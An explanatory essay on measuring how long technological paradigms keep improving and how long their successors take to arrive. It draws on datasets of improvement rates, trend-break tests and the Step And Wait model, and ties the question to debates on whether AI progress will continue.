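# How long technological paradigms last and how long their successors take to arrive

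## What a technological paradigm is and which durations can be measured

A technological paradigm is a way of performing a function based on one working principle, together with the methods engineers share for improving it. Incandescence is a paradigm for lighting, in which a current heats a filament until it glows. The steam piston is a paradigm for turning heat into motion. Most paradigms are eventually surpassed. Electronics, for example, ran on thermionic valves (vacuum tubes) until solid-state devices displaced them. Economists and forecasters study such successions to learn how long a technology keeps improving quickly, how soon a successor comes on the market, and how long the successor then takes to displace the older technology.

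How long paradigms last and how long their successors take to arrive matter for any forecast that looks more than a few years ahead, because most such forecasts extend a trend, usually from a single paradigm. If similar paradigms improved fast for about fifteen years and the present one has already done so for twelve, a two-year extrapolation is reasonable, but a twenty-year one needs a separate argument. Forecasts of artificial intelligence face this problem now. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) discusses whether the current paradigm can scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human intellectual work. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives one reason to think the answer matters little. It predicts that if scaling stalled, the leading laboratories would spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and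 progress would then resume from the same level at the same speed. This argument assumes that the gap between paradigms is short and that the successor starts at the performance the old paradigm had reached. Past technologies provide evidence on both assumptions.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely subjective disagreements over the history and future of technological change, so history may not settle them. Even so, a forecaster who assumes a gap of a few months between a paradigm and its successor has to say how unusual that would be if there is a list of dated cases to compare it with.

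### Paradigms and trajectories

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi adapted the term "technological paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific paradigms. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) describes a paradigm as an outlook, a definition of which problems are worth solving, and a set of accepted patterns for solving them. It includes scientific principles and a good deal of practical knowledge, some of which the people who use it understand imperfectly. Each paradigm has its own rules of search. In microelectronics, for instance, engineers look for ways to make circuits smaller.

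Because practitioners share these rules, their separate efforts push a technology in a fairly constant direction, which Dosi calls a trajectory. Civil aircraft, for example, improved for decades along stable trade-offs between horsepower, take-off weight, cruising speed, wing load and range. Dosi and Nelson call any advance along a trajectory "normal", however large or fast it is, and reserve "radical" for a change of paradigm. This distinction is useful for measuring durations because even a tenfold gain from better valves belongs to the old paradigm, while even a weak first product based on a new principle starts a new one.

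A change of paradigm can also change what counts as good performance. Valve designers worried about heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation far more. Determining when one paradigm overtook another therefore requires a common measure, such as calculations per dollar.

Dosi's paradigms are also fairly small things, such as the semiconductor or the internal combustion engine. The economists Carlota Perez and Christopher Freeman use "techno-economic paradigm" for a constellation of such paradigms, such as electricity. The lifetime of a constellation is a poor guide to the lifetime of any one paradigm in it. A paradigm also does not need a dominant design, the standard layout on which makers of a product often converge. Dosi and Nelson give the example of pharmaceuticals, where firms share a knowledge base and search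 methods although their molecules may have quite different structures.

### Performance curves and improvement rates

Dating a paradigm requires a record of performance. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "performance curve" for a plot of any performance measure against any measure of experience, such as cumulative production. Plotted against calendar time, a performance curve shows a technology's best performance or its cost, e.g. lumens per watt or dollars per calculation.

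Many such curves come close to a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, which means that performance grows by a constant proportion each year:

q(t) = q0 × exp(kt)

Performance after t years is q0 exp(kt), where q0 is performance at the start and k is the improvement rate. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) measures k as the slope of the logarithm of performance against time. Performance doubles when exp(kt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / k, or about 0.693/k.

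Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, cite measured rates that run from 3.1% to 65% a year across technologies. At k = 0.031 performance doubles in 22.4 years. At k = 0.65 it doubles in 1.07 years, or about thirteen months. (These are continuous rates. A technology with k = 0.65 ends each year 92% better than it began; one that was just 65% better after a year would need 1.38 years to double. At 3.1% the two readings differ by only a few months.)

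Two dated observations are enough to estimate a rough rate, k = ln(q2/q1) / (t2 − t1). *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) reports that lithium-ion battery costs fell 90 percent from 2010 through 2018. A dollar bought ten times as much battery capacity after eight years, so k is ln(10)/8, or about 0.29 per year, and cost halved about every 2.4 years.

### S-curves and envelopes

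The best-known picture of a paradigm's life is the S-curve, which, unlike a constant rate, has an end built into it. Popularised by the management consultant Richard Foster in 1986, it shows performance rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Gans and colleagues explain the shape by a shift in what innovators do. Early on they explore, and much of their work fails, teaching them something without raising performance. Once they know what works they exploit it, and each unit of research yields more. Eventually the easy improvements run out or the design nears a physical limit. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the power of the wind as such a limit for sailing ships.

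The S-curve is the shape forecasters use most often, at least among the studies that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) observes that most studies reporting S-curves cover short periods. A short stretch of a noisy exponential can easily look like an S. Clayton Christensen, who is usually cited in support of the curve, found that the flattening in his own data was specific to individual firms. Rebecca Henderson found that the performance of optical photolithography, the process that prints circuits on chips, did not stay flat. A random walk around an exponential fits large collections of performance data better than an S-curve does. Other series fit neither shape, and the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard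 Tellis describe them as long waits interrupted by steps.

Part of this disagreement may come from the unit of study. Singh and colleagues track the record-breaking performance of a "technology domain", the set of artifacts that fulfil one function using one recognisable body of knowledge. This is close to a paradigm, but if "body of knowledge" is read broadly, a domain could include several working principles. The domain could then keep improving at a constant rate while the performance of the technologies within it levelled off one after another.

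Another complication is that Foster's horizontal axis shows research effort, not years. A technology whose returns to effort are falling can still improve steadily over time if its developers keep raising their spending. Gans and colleagues add that the curve depends on developers' choices as well as on nature. The electric-car companies Better Place and Tesla both started from lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around existing batteries, with stations where drivers would swap an empty one for a full one, while Tesla began with an expensive sports car and kept developing the battery. Better Place sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Judging the technology by Better Place's results would have meant declaring it finished far too early. A plateau in an old record may likewise show only that developers stopped trying to improve the technology.

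For these reasons, it is safer to measure when improvement slowed than to assume that it had to slow. The MIT slides say the S-curve "is not a magic forecasting tool."

Above the single curves lies the envelope, the best performance available at each date from any paradigm that serves the same function. (Forecasting guides such as MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* draw it as a smooth line touching successive S-curves.) An envelope can climb steadily even though every paradigm beneath it flattens. Suppose that a series of paradigms, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, follows

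q_n(t) = 10^n / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (t − 20n)))

Each paradigm has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, and reaches half of it twenty years after its predecessor reached half of its own. Neighbouring curves cross when the newer paradigm is at about 10% of its ceiling and improving by 27% a year, and the older one is at 98% of its ceiling and improving by less than 1% a year. Each paradigm therefore holds the record for twenty years. The envelope rises tenfold in that time, which averages 11.5% a year, or a doubling every six years. On a logarithmic chart, the envelope is above a straight line through the crossing points by at most a little more than a factor of two, which is hard to see when the chart spans a century and a factor of 100,000.

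Physicists plot the energy of successive particle accelerators on the Livingston plot. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) attributes the rise in energy mainly to a succession of new technologies, and less to the further development of existing machines.

The invented series rises steadily only if successors arrive on time. If the next paradigm comes ten years late, the record rises by only about 2% over the extra decade. The Astral Codex Ten argument is in effect a forecast for an envelope, and it holds only if the successor is nearly ready when the current paradigm slows. A smooth envelope in the past shows that successors arrived in time, but not how long any of them lasted or how close the succession came to failing.

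### Four durations

"How long did it last?" has at least four answers for any paradigm, and they need different data.

The run of fast gains is the number of years in which a paradigm improves at or above a stated rate. The phrase is meaningless without that rate, since almost anything improves a little for a very long time.

The introduction gap is the number of years between the first commercial use of one paradigm and the first commercial use of the next. Laboratory demonstrations and patents do not count, because they can precede a product that people can buy by decades.

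The crossover is the date when the successor's best performance first exceeds the incumbent's. It becomes a duration once one counts from some earlier event, such as the successor's introduction. If both technologies improve at constant rates, the wait from any starting date is

t = ln(qI/qS) / (kS − kI)

where qI and qS are the performance of the incumbent and the successor on that date, and kI and kS are their rates. A successor that improves no faster than the incumbent never catches up.

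The takeover time is the number of years a successor needs to go from 10% to 90% of the market, unless a source uses other shares. Market share also tends to follow an S-curve, which is easy to confuse with Foster's S-curve for performance. Share must flatten because it cannot exceed 100%, but performance has no such arithmetical limit. Benson and Magee distinguish the two curves but propose that adoption should start to accelerate at about the crossover, when the new technology becomes good enough for some customers. They tested this on the internet's replacement of mailed CDs and DVDs, using the amount of music or video delivered per dollar, and concluded that both cases support the link, though two such similar cases are limited evidence.

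An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Machine A goes on sale in 1900 and makes 100 kilograms of ice per unit of fuel. It improves at 10% a year until 1910, when it makes 272 kilograms, and at 1% a year from then on. Machine B works on a different principle and goes on sale in 1940. By then A makes 367 kilograms and B makes a quarter of that, 92, but B improves at 8% a year. The crossover formula gives ln 4 / (0.08 − 0.01), or 19.8 years, so B passes A around 1960, when both make about 450 kilograms. Ice makers replace their equipment slowly, so B has 10% of the market in 1965 and 90% in 1992.

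With a threshold of 5% a year, A's run of fast gains lasted 10 years. The introduction gap was 40 years, the crossover came 60 years after A's introduction, and the takeover took 27 years. All of these figures are correct, but a writer could make the technology look short-lived or almost permanent by choosing which one to call "the lifetime of machine A". Lowering the threshold to 1% would also make A look almost permanent, since its run of fast gains would then never have ended.

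The most important period for a forecaster may be one that none of the four durations measures directly. From 1910 to 1960, A's run of fast gains was over and B had not yet overtaken it, so the best available machine improved by only 1% a year. B was on sale for the last twenty of those years, but a buyer who cared only about performance would have had no reason to choose it. A table of historical cases should record the dates of the end of the run and the crossover, because those two dates are enough to measure this slow period.

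| Paradigm | Introduction | Run of fast gains (rate) | Successor's introduction | Crossover | Takeover (10% to 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1900 | 1900–1910, 10 years (10% a year) | 1940, a gap of 40 years | 1960 | 1965–1992, 27 years |
| Machine B | 1940 | 1940–1995, 55+ years (8% a year) | None by 1995 | None by 1995 | None by 1995 |

The first date column gives first commercial use. Each run of fast gains is listed with its average rate. The threshold for fast gains, here 5% a year, has to be the same for every case in a comparison. The last three columns describe the successor's arrival, so they are in the row of the paradigm it displaced.

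The plus sign in B's row marks a censored duration. B was still running when the record stopped in 1995, so its lifetime is known only to exceed 55 years. Dropping B would bias the list towards short lifetimes, because the paradigms that last longest are the most likely to be still running. Recording its lifetime as exactly 55 years would bias the list the same way. Deep learning's duration is also censored, because it is still improving. The takeover cell stays empty where a historian has good performance figures but no market shares, which is common for older machines.

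## Choosing a performance measure and a dataset

All the dates in such a table depend on how the researcher measured performance. A different measure can move a crossover by decades or make a period of fast gains disappear, so the researcher has to choose a measure before dating anything. Anyone who uses an existing dataset also adopts the choices of the people who compiled it.

### What to measure

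The first step is to define the function, because one paradigm can succeed another only if both do the same job. Defining the function as producing light includes candles, filament lamps and LEDs, while defining it as making a filament glow includes only incandescence, which could then never have a successor. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) uses a "functional performance metric", which measures how well a technology does its job and includes the factors that affect a purchase. For solar panels, the metric is watts per dollar.

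Two records of the same function may still not be comparable if they use different measures. In *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, Triulzi and Magee (2020) measure incandescent lighting in lumen-hours per dollar, which rose by 4.5% a year, and LEDs in lumens per lamp, which rose by 36% a year. LED lamps could have become brighter for years while costing far more than incandescent bulbs, so these two rates cannot show when LEDs overtook incandescent lighting.

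A researcher also has to decide whether to follow one device or a whole domain. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) concludes that an exponential in time describes long-term change better when the data come from many designs. Experience curves, which plot cost against cumulative production, may suit a single design made in one factory. A single model stops improving when its maker drops it, which may happen long before the paradigm ends. A whole domain may be too broad because it can contain several paradigms. The natural unit for measuring a paradigm's lifetime is the set of all designs that rest on the same working principle.

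The next choice is whether to measure performance or cost. A computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and no single number captures them all. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, use the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because it lets them compare many different technologies. They admit that the unit may change over time. For example, a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from an early one sold separately.

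Chips show how much this choice matters. Triulzi and Magee count transistors per processor, which rose by 36% a year between 1972 and 2006. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, find that the cost of a transistor fell at a continuous rate of 50% a year over a 38-year record. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, attributes a 20% to 30% annual decline in manufacturing cost to progress in chipmaking, equivalent to a continuous rate of 22% to 36%. With a threshold of 40% a year, chips had a run of fast gains lasting decades by Farmer and Lafond's measure and none by the other two.

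Laboratory records usually run ahead of anything on sale. Triulzi and Magee's record for superconductors gives the critical temperature, a material property that is a poor guide to what a customer could buy. A series that starts with laboratory results and switches to commercial products can show a stall that never happened. The best commercial product is the safer choice for crossovers and takeovers, and laboratory results can go in a separate column.

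Finally, a researcher can combine several measures into one, but multiplying measures adds their improvement rates. If q = a × b / c, then

k_q = k_a + k_b − k_c

Triulzi and Magee measure industrial stereolithography, a form of 3D printing, by printing speed times build volume, divided by layer thickness, machine size and cost. This composite improved by 37.6% a year. Five factors that each improved by 7.5% a year would give almost the same figure. If the threshold for fast improvement were 10%, the composite would count as fast even though each factor would count as slow. Where buyers disagreed about what mattered, it is better to keep the measures separate and give a crossover date for each.

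### Four datasets

Béla Nagy and collaborators built the Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute. Nagy and colleagues (2013) used 62 technologies from it, with annual records of 10 to 39 years drawn from research articles, government reports and market studies. They included a technology if its unit had kept the same function throughout and they could find both cost and production for at least ten consecutive years. Beyond that, they used whatever data were available. They collected production figures to compare Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which it falls with cumulative production. The two laws forecast almost equally well.

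Farmer and Lafond took most of their 66 cost series from the same database, added a few others, such as DNA sequencing, and dropped near-duplicates. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) publishes the series, which run from 1929 to 2013, though few cover much of that period. Farmer and Lafond kept only the 53 technologies with a statistically significant improvement. The 13 they dropped include crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. Of the 53, 39 are chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data stops abruptly because it comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

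The MIT data measure functional performance, sometimes per dollar, whereas the Santa Fe data measure unit cost. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) analyse 28 domains, and Triulzi and Magee add permanent magnets and hybrid corn. The 30 series contain 398 observations from 1858 to 2015, with between 5 (fuel cells) and 35 (solar panels) in each. To calculate a rate of improvement, the MIT researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of performance. They use only points that set a new record and, where the series is long enough, only points after 1976, when their patent data begin.

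The fourth dataset estimates improvement rates for technologies whose performance nobody has measured. Singh, Triulzi and Magee published the final version as *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021). They sorted 97.2% of US patents into 1,757 domains, based on the overlap between the American and international patent classifications. Milling machines, for example, are the patents that belong to both US class 409 and international class B23C. They then calculated the centrality of each domain's patents, which is higher when more chains of citations run through them. Finally, they fitted a regression to the 30 measured domains and used it to convert centrality into an improvement rate.

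Triulzi and Magee list patent-based estimates beside measured rates for 30 domains, and the estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate in 21 of them. For electronic computation, though, the estimate is 102% a year and the measured rate is 33%. Estimates for other domains are probably no better, because the method is calibrated on these 30. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the measured domains cover less than 15% of US patents, and researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in software or clinical medicine. The fastest domains in the dataset are mostly software, so the highest rates are the least supported by measurement.

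### The spread of improvement rates

In the MIT set, improvement rates range from 1.2% a year for hybrid corn to 65% for optical telecommunications. The median is just under 15%, which doubles performance about every 4.7 years.

| Domain | Measure | Years (points) | Measured rate | Doubling time | Patent-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 (13) | 65.1% | 1.1 years | 37.5% |
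| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 (12) | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 43.6% |
| Electronic computation | Computations per second | 1943–2007 (19) | 33.0% | 2.1 years | 102.0% |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × speed | 1926–1975 (12) | 12.2% | 5.7 years | 5.9% |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 (35) | 9.5% | 7.3 years | 16.1% |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 (13) | 7.0% | 9.9 years | 12.1% |
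| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 1896–2002 (24) | 5.7% | 12.2 years | 12.4% |
| Incandescent lighting | Lumen-hours per dollar | 1883–1990 (9) | 4.5% | 15.4 years | 10.1% |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1996–2015 (20) | 1.2% | 58 years | 4.8% |

Costs fall more slowly in Farmer and Lafond's data. The median decline among the 53 improving technologies is about 7% a year, and only DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes exceed 12%. The patent-based rates run from 2% a year, for hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216%, for systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year. All three distributions have many slow technologies and a few very fast ones, mostly concerned with information. A threshold of 20% for a run of fast gains would therefore exclude most technologies, however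 long their paradigms lasted.

In these records, each technology improves at a roughly constant rate. Magee and colleagues found that a constant rate fits all 28 domains with an r² above 0.7, meaning that it accounts for over 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance. But a high r² doesn't rule out a large slowdown. If a technology improved by 20% a year for ten years and then by 10% a year for another ten, a single straight line would still fit the logarithm of its performance with an r² of 0.97. Magee and colleagues treat the exponential as a foundation for more complex relationships, since even their best fits are imperfect.

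Some records contradict a constant rate of improvement. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy and colleagues examined six long series, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and rejected a single exponential in all six. Doubling times had shortened. DNA sequencing records also show acceleration, over a shorter period. Base pairs per dollar rose by 29% a year in the MIT record for 1970 to 2004 and by 84% a year in Farmer and Lafond's record for 2001 to 2013. The second series is very noisy, but the gap between the two rates is more than twice its standard error if the yearly shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond suggest that an exponential may be a reasonable approximation over 50 years or less.

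### Telling a slowdown from noise

Fitting a line treats each year's deviation as a temporary accident, after which the technology returns to its trend. Farmer and Lafond assume that the accidents last. In their model, a random walk with drift, the logarithm of cost, y, follows

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

where μ is the average yearly change (negative if cost is falling) and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. A bad year raises the starting point for every later year. The best forecast is the latest cost, extended at the average past rate. Over τ years, the variance of its error is

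K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks. The second comes from having estimated the rate imperfectly, and it dominates when the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and estimating each rate from just five yearly changes. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted until Farmer and Lafond let each shock carry over partly into the next year. Errors also shrank as they used longer records, up to 16 years, as expected if the underlying rates were stable. Some evidence suggests that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years, though few series are long enough to test this.

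The model shows how long a slowdown must last before anyone can distinguish it from bad luck. Suppose that the rate drops by d. An unchanged technology would do as badly by chance less than 5% of the time only after about

τ = (1.645 × K / d)²

years. Solar module costs fell by about 10% a year with K = 0.15, so if they stopped falling altogether, it would take six years to notice. If the rate only halved, it would take 24 years, because the waiting time depends on the square of d. A complete stop would show after two years in memory chips (45% a year, K = 0.38) and after some forty years in primary aluminium (2% a year, K = 0.08).

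These figures are optimistic because they assume the old rate is known exactly and shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond's full model drops both assumptions and gives about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, even if nothing about the technology had changed. Seventeen years with no net gain would therefore be only just surprising. The end of a run of fast gains is best given as a range of dates, and for slow technologies that range may be longer than the run itself.

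### What the records leave out

Most of these series are too short to cover a paradigm's whole life. Among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, the median series has 15 annual observations, and only six have more than 30. Their finding that sudden trend changes are too rare to ruin forecasts applies to horizons of up to about 20 years. If a paradigm improved steadily for 40 years and then stopped, such data would usually show only the steady improvement.

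Failed technologies are also missing from both datasets. A product that left the market after six years could not meet Nagy and colleagues' ten-year minimum, and Farmer and Lafond removed technologies that showed no clear improvement. The average improvement rate in either dataset is therefore too high for forecasting a new technology that may not survive. The MIT researchers' use of record-setting points has a similar effect within each series. A year without a new record adds no observation, so a long stall appears only as a gap between two points, and the fitted line runs across it.

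The longest series avoid some of these problems but often contain more than one paradigm. Electronic computation from 1943 to 2007 includes both valves and transistors, and its single rate of 33% a year describes the envelope of the two. A steady envelope is compatible with clear breaks between technological eras, although Nintil's *No great technological stagnation* quotes Koh and Magee's suggestion that steady progress within each functional category should make us hesitate to accept such breaks. To find the breaks, a researcher has to separate the record by working principle, as Ashish Sood, Gerard Tellis and colleagues did for a smaller set of 25 technologies.

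## Deciding where one paradigm ends and the next begins

Researchers have divided performance records in at least four ways: at a new scientific principle, a new dominant design, a break in the slope of the curve, or a change of market leader. These events can be decades apart, so the choice of rule affects how many paradigms a list contains and how long each one lasts.

### Principles, designs and market leaders

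Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, define a technology as a platform that rests on a unique scientific principle and on which firms make products for a particular market. They first used this definition in 2005. By this definition, incandescence, fluorescence and LEDs are separate technologies, while a new filament material changes only a component and a compact fluorescent bulb changes only the design. They date each technology from its first commercial product and find 36 technologies in seven markets, including printers and painkillers.

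This rule follows from the definition of a paradigm, and a researcher can apply it without performance data. But it doesn't show whether the new principle mattered. Of the 36 technologies, 45% never overtook the dominant technology in performance or displaced its leading firm. The rule also doesn't specify how finely to divide principles. In computer memory, Sood and Tellis count floppy disks and hard disks as one technology because both are magnetic, but they separate vacuum tubes from electrostatic storage tubes, which are a kind of vacuum tube.

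The management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson describe a cycle that begins with a discontinuity, a large jump based on new technology. Rival designs then compete until one becomes dominant, and firms improve it in small steps until the next discontinuity. By this method, a major redesign can start a new paradigm even if it keeps the old principle. Each paradigm also has two possible starting dates, the discontinuity and the emergence of the dominant design, and nobody can identify a dominant design until its rivals have lost. In complex products, the whole machine and each of its parts can have dominant designs that emerge at different times. Where no design becomes dominant, as in pharmaceuticals, the cycle never completes.

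Tushman and Anderson also distinguish discontinuities that build on firms' existing skills from ones that make these skills useless. Counting only the second kind would produce fewer, longer paradigms.

Business histories often use a change of market leader to mark the boundary between paradigms. Sood and Tellis count a change only when a firm selling the new technology gains a larger market share than the biggest firm selling the old one. This rule misses transitions in which the leading firm adopts the new technology and keeps its lead. It also tends to give late dates. In their sample, changes of leading firm lag changes in performance leadership by about ten years. The new leader may not be the firm that introduced the technology. Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays (LCDs), but Samsung became the market leader.

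Performance leadership can change hands more than once, so it doesn't always give a clean boundary between paradigms. Sood and Tellis found four repeated crossings, two in computer memory and two in lighting. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes another in computer monitors. LCDs first overtook cathode-ray tubes in 1996, the tubes regained the lead for a few years, and LCDs passed them for good in 2001. The tubes had entered the market in 1929 and LCDs in 1967. The tube paradigm therefore lasted 38 years if it ended when LCDs went on sale, 67 if it ended at the first crossing, and 72 if it ended at the last.

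### Testing for a break in the slope

Researchers can find a break in the slope without knowing how the devices work, which makes the method attractive when technical histories are thin. But they may see breaks because they expect them. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments."

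Nagy and his co-authors therefore let the data choose the date. Their six series cover storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each measured both with and without cost. To each one they fitted a two-piece exponential:

log y(t) = α + βt + γ(t − τ) × I(t > τ) + ε(t)

Here y is performance and I equals 1 after the date τ and 0 before it. The improvement rate is β until τ and β + γ afterwards, and the two lines have to meet at τ. The last term, ε, is noise. The method tries every possible τ and keeps the one that makes the observed data most likely. Nagy and his co-authors also allowed for the fact that errors close together in time tend to be similar, using a covariance of

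σ² × exp(−|t − t′| / ρ)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and ρ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Without this, a few good years in a row could look like a new trend.

A two-piece curve always fits at least as well as a single exponential, so it must fit better by more than chance would allow to be evidence of a break. Nagy and his co-authors used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each curve, and the two-piece curve passed it every time. The p-values may be somewhat too small, because the usual form of the test assumes that τ has a meaning even when there is no break, and it does not. A researcher can check this by simulating many series with a constant rate and realistic noise, fitting a break to each, and counting how often the fit improves as much as it did in the real record.

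Rejecting a constant rate does not establish a break, since the rate could have risen smoothly. Nagy and his co-authors tried two smooth alternatives. In one, a hyperbola, the doubling time shrinks steadily until it reaches zero at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so the trend would have to fail before then. In the other, a double exponential, the improvement rate itself grows exponentially. They compared the curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower scores are better:

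BIC = p × ln(N) − 2 × ln(L)

where p is the number of parameters, N the number of observations and L the likelihood. For a series of 30 points, the two extra parameters of the two-piece curve cost 2 × ln(30), or 6.8, so it beats the single exponential only if it raises ln(L) by more than 3.4. The two-piece curve scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to settle which was right.

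A hypothetical case shows why it is hard to tell where one paradigm ends and the next begins. Suppose a technology's improvement rate rises smoothly from 10% to 30% a year over sixty years, so that its performance grows about 160,000-fold. A fitted two-piece curve that improves at 15% a year for the first thirty years and 25% for the next thirty stays within about 21% of the true path. Ordinary noise would hide a gap of that size, so a researcher could reasonably report either one sharp break at year 30 or none. Yet twenty years after the record ends, forecasts from the two curves would differ by a factor of more than six.

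Nagy and his co-authors do not interpret their breakpoints as technological revolutions. They also expect the two-piece curve to forecast badly, because once a researcher allows two trends there is no reason to rule out a third. The economist William Nordhaus had earlier concluded from his own measures of computer speed that a major break occurred around the Second World War.

Even a real break might not mark a change of paradigm, because a paradigm can speed up when its developers spend more on research. The formula above could also miss a change of paradigm, because it has no term for a jump in level. A successor that enters with much better performance and then improves at the same rate as its predecessor raises the curve without changing its slope. The storage series contains four types of device (punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks), and a curve with one break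 could not separate them all.

### Steps and waits

The opposite risk is mistaking a pause for an end. If a technology's best product has not improved for eight years, whether it is reasonable to declare its paradigm finished depends on how long such pauses usually last.

Sood and colleagues built the Step And Wait (SAW) model for this purpose. They followed the best commercial product of each technology in six markets: lighting, computer storage, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. The model counts any improvement, however small, as a step and the years between steps as a wait. They dropped one of their 26 technologies because it had only a single observation, which left 25 technologies and 804 technology-years of data.

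Some of the flatness comes from the way Sood and colleagues compiled the record. The performance of the best product on sale can change only when a firm launches a better one, so any such record rises in steps. When records were missing for some years, they filled them in if a later source showed that performance had not changed, but left them blank if it had. This keeps the flat years and loses some of the years in which performance changed. Only 11% of years are missing, so this probably matters little for the longest waits, but I would not read much into a wait of a year or two.

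The model has two parts. One predicts how long the next wait will be and the other how large the next step will be, both from gamma distributions (flexible distributions for positive quantities). Each technology has its own typical wait, but the model assumes that these typical waits come from a common distribution, so a technology with a short history can borrow from the others. If one leaves out the explanatory variables, the formula for the expected next wait simplifies to a weighted average:

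expected wait = [(a − 1) × m + K × n × T] / [(a − 1) + K × n]

Here m is the expected wait for a new technology with no history, T is this technology's average wait so far, and n is the number of waits it has had. The data determine a, which is larger when technologies resemble each other, and K, which is larger when waits are regular. For example, with a = 4, K = 1 and m = 5 years, a technology whose first three waits averaged 11 years has an expected next wait of 8 years. After thirty waits with the same average, its expected next wait would be about 10.5 years, because its own record would count for much more than the group's.

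The full version adjusts these predictions for the year a technology entered the market, its place in the order of entry, the number of competing technologies, and its earlier steps and waits. Having more competitors was associated with smaller steps and longer waits. The model is fairly simple to fit because the likelihood splits into a part for waits and a part for steps, so a researcher can maximise each separately, as Sood and colleagues show in their online appendix.

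To test the model, they withheld the last five years of every technology's record, ending in 2009. For each technology, they estimated the model from the earlier years of the other 24, added the technology's own earlier history, and predicted the missing five years. They did the same with other models: an exponential, three S-curves (logistic, Bass and Gompertz), two other models with irregular steps (Gupta and Tobit II), and a forecast of no change. They treated the smooth curves fairly generously, using data from other technologies to help fit each curve and making it pass through the last known observation.

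| Model | Median error | Median error with explanatory variables |
|---|---|---|
| SAW | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The errors seem to be in the natural logarithm of performance, so an error of 0.20 means the forecast was off by about 22%, and 0.45 means about 57%. SAW had the lowest median error and was best or tied for best in 10 of the 25 technologies. Without the explanatory variables, though, its lead over the "no change" forecast was small. With them, it was slightly worse than "no change" on Sood and colleagues' other measure, the error as a percentage of performance (7% against 6%). SAW also did badly where progress was rapid. For fibre optics its error was 1.21, a factor of more than three, and all the smooth curves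 did better.

I therefore take the test as good evidence that pauses are common, and weaker evidence for this particular model of them. Over five years, forecasts that assumed no change were much more accurate than forecasts that assumed exponential progress. It would be a mistake to extend that result to twenty years, because most of these technologies would have taken several steps in that time.

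The estimated mean waits differ a great deal between technologies, including technologies in the same market:

| Market | Mean wait between steps, in years |
|---|---|
| Computer storage | Magnetic 1.3, holographic 4.1, magneto-optical 4.5, semiconductor 5.0, optical 10.8 |
| Monitors | LCD 3.3, cathode-ray tube 3.6, plasma 4.1, liquid crystal on silicon 4.5, organic LED 5.1 |
| Printers | Inkjet 2.2, thermal 3.4, dot matrix 5.0, laser 5.2 |
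| Data transfer | Fibre optics 1.9, wireless 2.7, copper and aluminium wire 5.2 |
| Car batteries | Fuel cell 2.6, galvanic cell 5.7, flow cell 7.6 |

(Sood and colleagues' table lists the printers under "data transfer" and the cables under "desktop printer", which must be a mistake.) The median of these 20 waits is 4.3 years. Some lighting technologies had far longer waits, the longest being for incandescent lamps, at nearly 20 years on average.

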